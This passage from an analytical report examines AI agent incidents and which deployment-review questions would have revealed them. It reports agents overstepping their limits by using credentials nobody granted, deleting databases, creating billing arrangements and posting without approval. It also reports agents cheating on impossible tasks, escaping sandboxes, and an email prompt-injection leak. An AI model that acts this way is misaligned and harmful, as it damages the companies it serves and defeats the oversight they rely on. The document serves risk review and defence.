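The ratio divides the chance of harm for agents with broad credentials by the chance for other agents. If there are M incidents among N agents, and the share s of agents with broad credentials accounts for a fraction f of the incidents, the first chance is fM/(sN) and the second is (1 − f)M/((1 − s)N). M and N cancel in the ratio.

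| Share of all agents with broad credentials (s) | Risk ratio if f is 80% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.44 |

The same 80% could mean that agents with broad credentials are 16 times as risky as other agents, equally risky, or less risky. Even a reliable risk ratio wouldn't prove that the credentials caused the harm, since companies may give broad access to agents that also do riskier work.

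Both f and s are missing. Companies don't publish how many agents they run or what those agents can access. Enkrypt AI describes the registry as recording what each agent could touch and whether a safeguard held, but most of that information is missing. Kumar and colleagues list tool access as unknown for all 487 records. They exclude authority, reversibility and the size of financial losses from their analysis because too few sources mention them. For 390 records (80%), the source doesn't show whether a safeguard worked.

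The incidents that become public are also an uneven sample. Halamish and Tokarev expect companies to keep quiet about leaked secrets and excessive permissions, which often cause no visible damage. A deleted database is much harder to hide. Data loss may therefore rank first in the ROGUE-AI catalogue partly because people notice and report it more often than leaked secrets.

### Ratings that follow the product

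The incidents are better evidence of what a reviewer can overlook, since one well-documented case is enough to reveal a gap. Reviews commonly leave a gap when a company rates a product and applies that rating to every use. The maker of a coding agent can describe how the agent asks for approval, but the customer decides which database it connects to, what work it gets and whether the approval prompts stay on.

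The work assigned to an agent can greatly affect whether it causes harm. When Wang, Alam and colleagues replayed the first harmful step of 208 sessions, they also changed one thing at a time. In 63 sessions, the harm fell by at least half when they removed the task's request for the step or the pressure to take it. In 53 sessions, a warning about the hazard had the same effect whether it came early or late, which suggests the agent had never seen the hazard. The customer usually controls both the task and the environment containing the hazard, so a rating of the product can't cover them.

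A reviewer can look for such hazards by walking through the job as the agent would do it. The researchers checked their replications this way, using an AI reviewer to trace the normal course of the work and see whether it led to the hazard. In the Replit rebuild, a reviewer who followed the work as far as the tests would find the shared database without having to predict any strange behaviour by the agent. But the researchers already knew which hazard they were looking for, so the method is harder to apply before an incident.

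### Credentials that nobody granted

A review form typically asks which accounts the agent will use. The team can answer truthfully and still leave out dangerous credentials, such as the token that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file or the saved sign-in in the simulated Medicare portal. Halamish and Tokarev mention a user who reported that Claude Code had brought up API keys from local files that nobody meant it to read. The agent could use these credentials even though the company had not granted them.

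A better inventory lists every key and password in the files, browser profiles and program settings that the agent can read. It also has to record what each one gives access to, as PocketOS's domain token showed.

A company could also test the deployment by running a reckless agent in an isolated copy. In experiments by Wang, Alam and colleagues, such an agent was a fairly good guide to what ordinary agents might do. They ran an inexpensive model through each replication two or three times, with orders to follow every instruction it read. It did no harm in 44 of the 51 replications in which the five main models had caused none, but in only 6 of the 55 in which at least one of them had caused harm.

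The method is limited outside the laboratory because a safe copy of a company's systems normally leaves out working passwords, so it may also leave out the forgotten token that the test should find. The company would have to put harmless replacements in the same places, and for that it would first need an inventory of its credentials and their locations.

### Approvals that go out of date

An agent's model, tools and instructions can change after a reviewer approves it. Earlier examples include the tool whose description changed and the OpenClaw agent that apparently lost its instruction to wait. An agent can even change its own access. Halamish and Tokarev cite a report from another Claude Code user, who found that the agent had created a new Google Cloud project and a billing arrangement without clear authorisation. The trigger is uncertain, but a list of the agent's accounts from the day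 before would no longer have been complete.

An annual review will miss most such changes. A company could instead repeat the relevant part of the review whenever someone adds a tool, changes a password or switches models, much as Feng and colleagues' certificates would require. Part of the check on a new model can be cheap. Wang, Alam and colleagues estimate that running their full set of replications on one model costs between $0.54 and $47.

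In a test on replicated incidents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused no harm in five replications where at least four earlier models had. The test was incomplete because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 replications and a setup error ruled out 15 more. It also covers only public incidents rebuilt in a simulated setting. A good result would show that a new model avoids some known mistakes, but a company would still have to check how the model behaves with the company's own tools and files.

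### Advice that people carry out

An agent that only gives advice will usually get a low autonomy level because a person decides what to do with each answer. But the person may follow the advice without checking it. Kumar and colleagues found 36 records in the registry in which a person took the consequential action, relying on an AI system's output. Realized harm occurred in 31 of them (86%), compared with 33% of the 380 records in which the agent acted.

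The 86% doesn't mean that advice is more dangerous than action, because people rarely report bad advice that was ignored or followed without consequences. Kumar and colleagues don't give the autonomy labels for these 36 records, so we don't know how many involved low-rated systems. The records do show that real parties can be harmed even when the system doesn't take the last step.

Meta had an incident of this kind in March 2026. A software engineer used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information, which broke the story, reported that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the colleague followed the advice, which contained inaccurate information, and for almost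 two hours some engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta ranked the incident at its second-highest severity level, according to Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*.

Meta blamed the employee who acted. Its spokesperson said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", that a notice identified it as a bot, and that further checks by the engineer would have prevented the problem. The company also said nobody had mishandled user data. Meta has an interest in this version, but its central point, that the agent did not change anyone's access itself, is plausible.

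The agent's part was still larger than Meta's description suggests, because the engineer who had asked for the analysis had no chance to read the answer before the agent posted it. Requiring approval before posting would have given him that chance, although he might have missed the mistake. Engadget adds that Meta's internal report mentioned other problems that contributed to the breach, but doesn't say what they were. The public record of the case, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, is based on a single press report, so it can't identify them either.

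A reviewer would probably have rated an agent that analyses technical questions at level 1 or 2. A wider profile might not have revealed the risk either, since ARC, for example, gives advisory agents its lowest score for action authority. The agent may have had no permission to change who could see the data, but the person who followed its advice did, and that person's credentials determined how much damage a wrong answer could do.

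To catch this, a reviewer has to ask who will act on the agent's answers and what those people can change. An error in a lunch menu summary does little harm whoever reads it. When the agent gives advice about access permissions, the company could require a second engineer to check the resulting change, as it might for advice from a new colleague.

### Six incidents and the questions that fit them

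The table lists six incidents, the property that mattered most in each, and a question that would have revealed it. The questions have an unfair advantage because they were written after the outcomes were known. A fair test would fix the questions in advance and also count how often they flagged agents that never caused trouble. The levels are approximate.

| Incident | Level | Property that mattered | Review question | Could the reviewer have known the answer? |
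|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | 4 or 5 | Credential breadth | Which working keys can the agent find, and what does each one open? | Yes, by searching the files and checking the token's permissions |
| Replit deletion | 4 | Credential breadth | Does any development work use the live database? | Yes, from the way Replit had set up the database |
| OpenClaw inbox | 4 on paper, 5 in effect | Run duration | Where is the instruction to wait stored, and can the agent delete emails without it? | Mostly: the permission to delete was visible, but the loss of the instruction was harder to foresee |
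| EchoLeak | 1 | External access | Can a stranger's email reach the assistant, and can the assistant send data out? | Partly: customers knew that it read their email, but not about the flaw that let data out |
| Meta's forum advice | 1 or 2 | Credential breadth of the people who use its answers | Who acts on the agent's answers, and what can they change? | Partly: Meta knew who used the forum, but not which answer would be wrong |
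| Hugging Face breach | 5 | External access | Which outside parties can the agents reach? | Probably not: the plan was to keep them off the internet |

A fuller review would probably have missed the risk of the Hugging Face breach as well. According to METR's investigation, agents with an impossible task tried to cheat through an internal package repository (a shared store of software) and noticed agents in other sandboxes there. A reviewer could have listed the repository as a shared service but might easily have considered it harmless. The later break-in also depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure, which a description of an agent's permissions doesn't include.

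Asking what would happen if the isolation failed might have led OpenAI to test the barriers or set an alarm for unexpected network traffic, although it would not have identified Hugging Face as the victim.

The Medicare portal would have been even harder to anticipate. An agent that researches public spending needs web access, and a reviewer at OpenAI could not practically have listed the faults of every government website the agent might visit. Closer monitoring could have helped OpenAI warn sooner, even if no review had predicted the breach.
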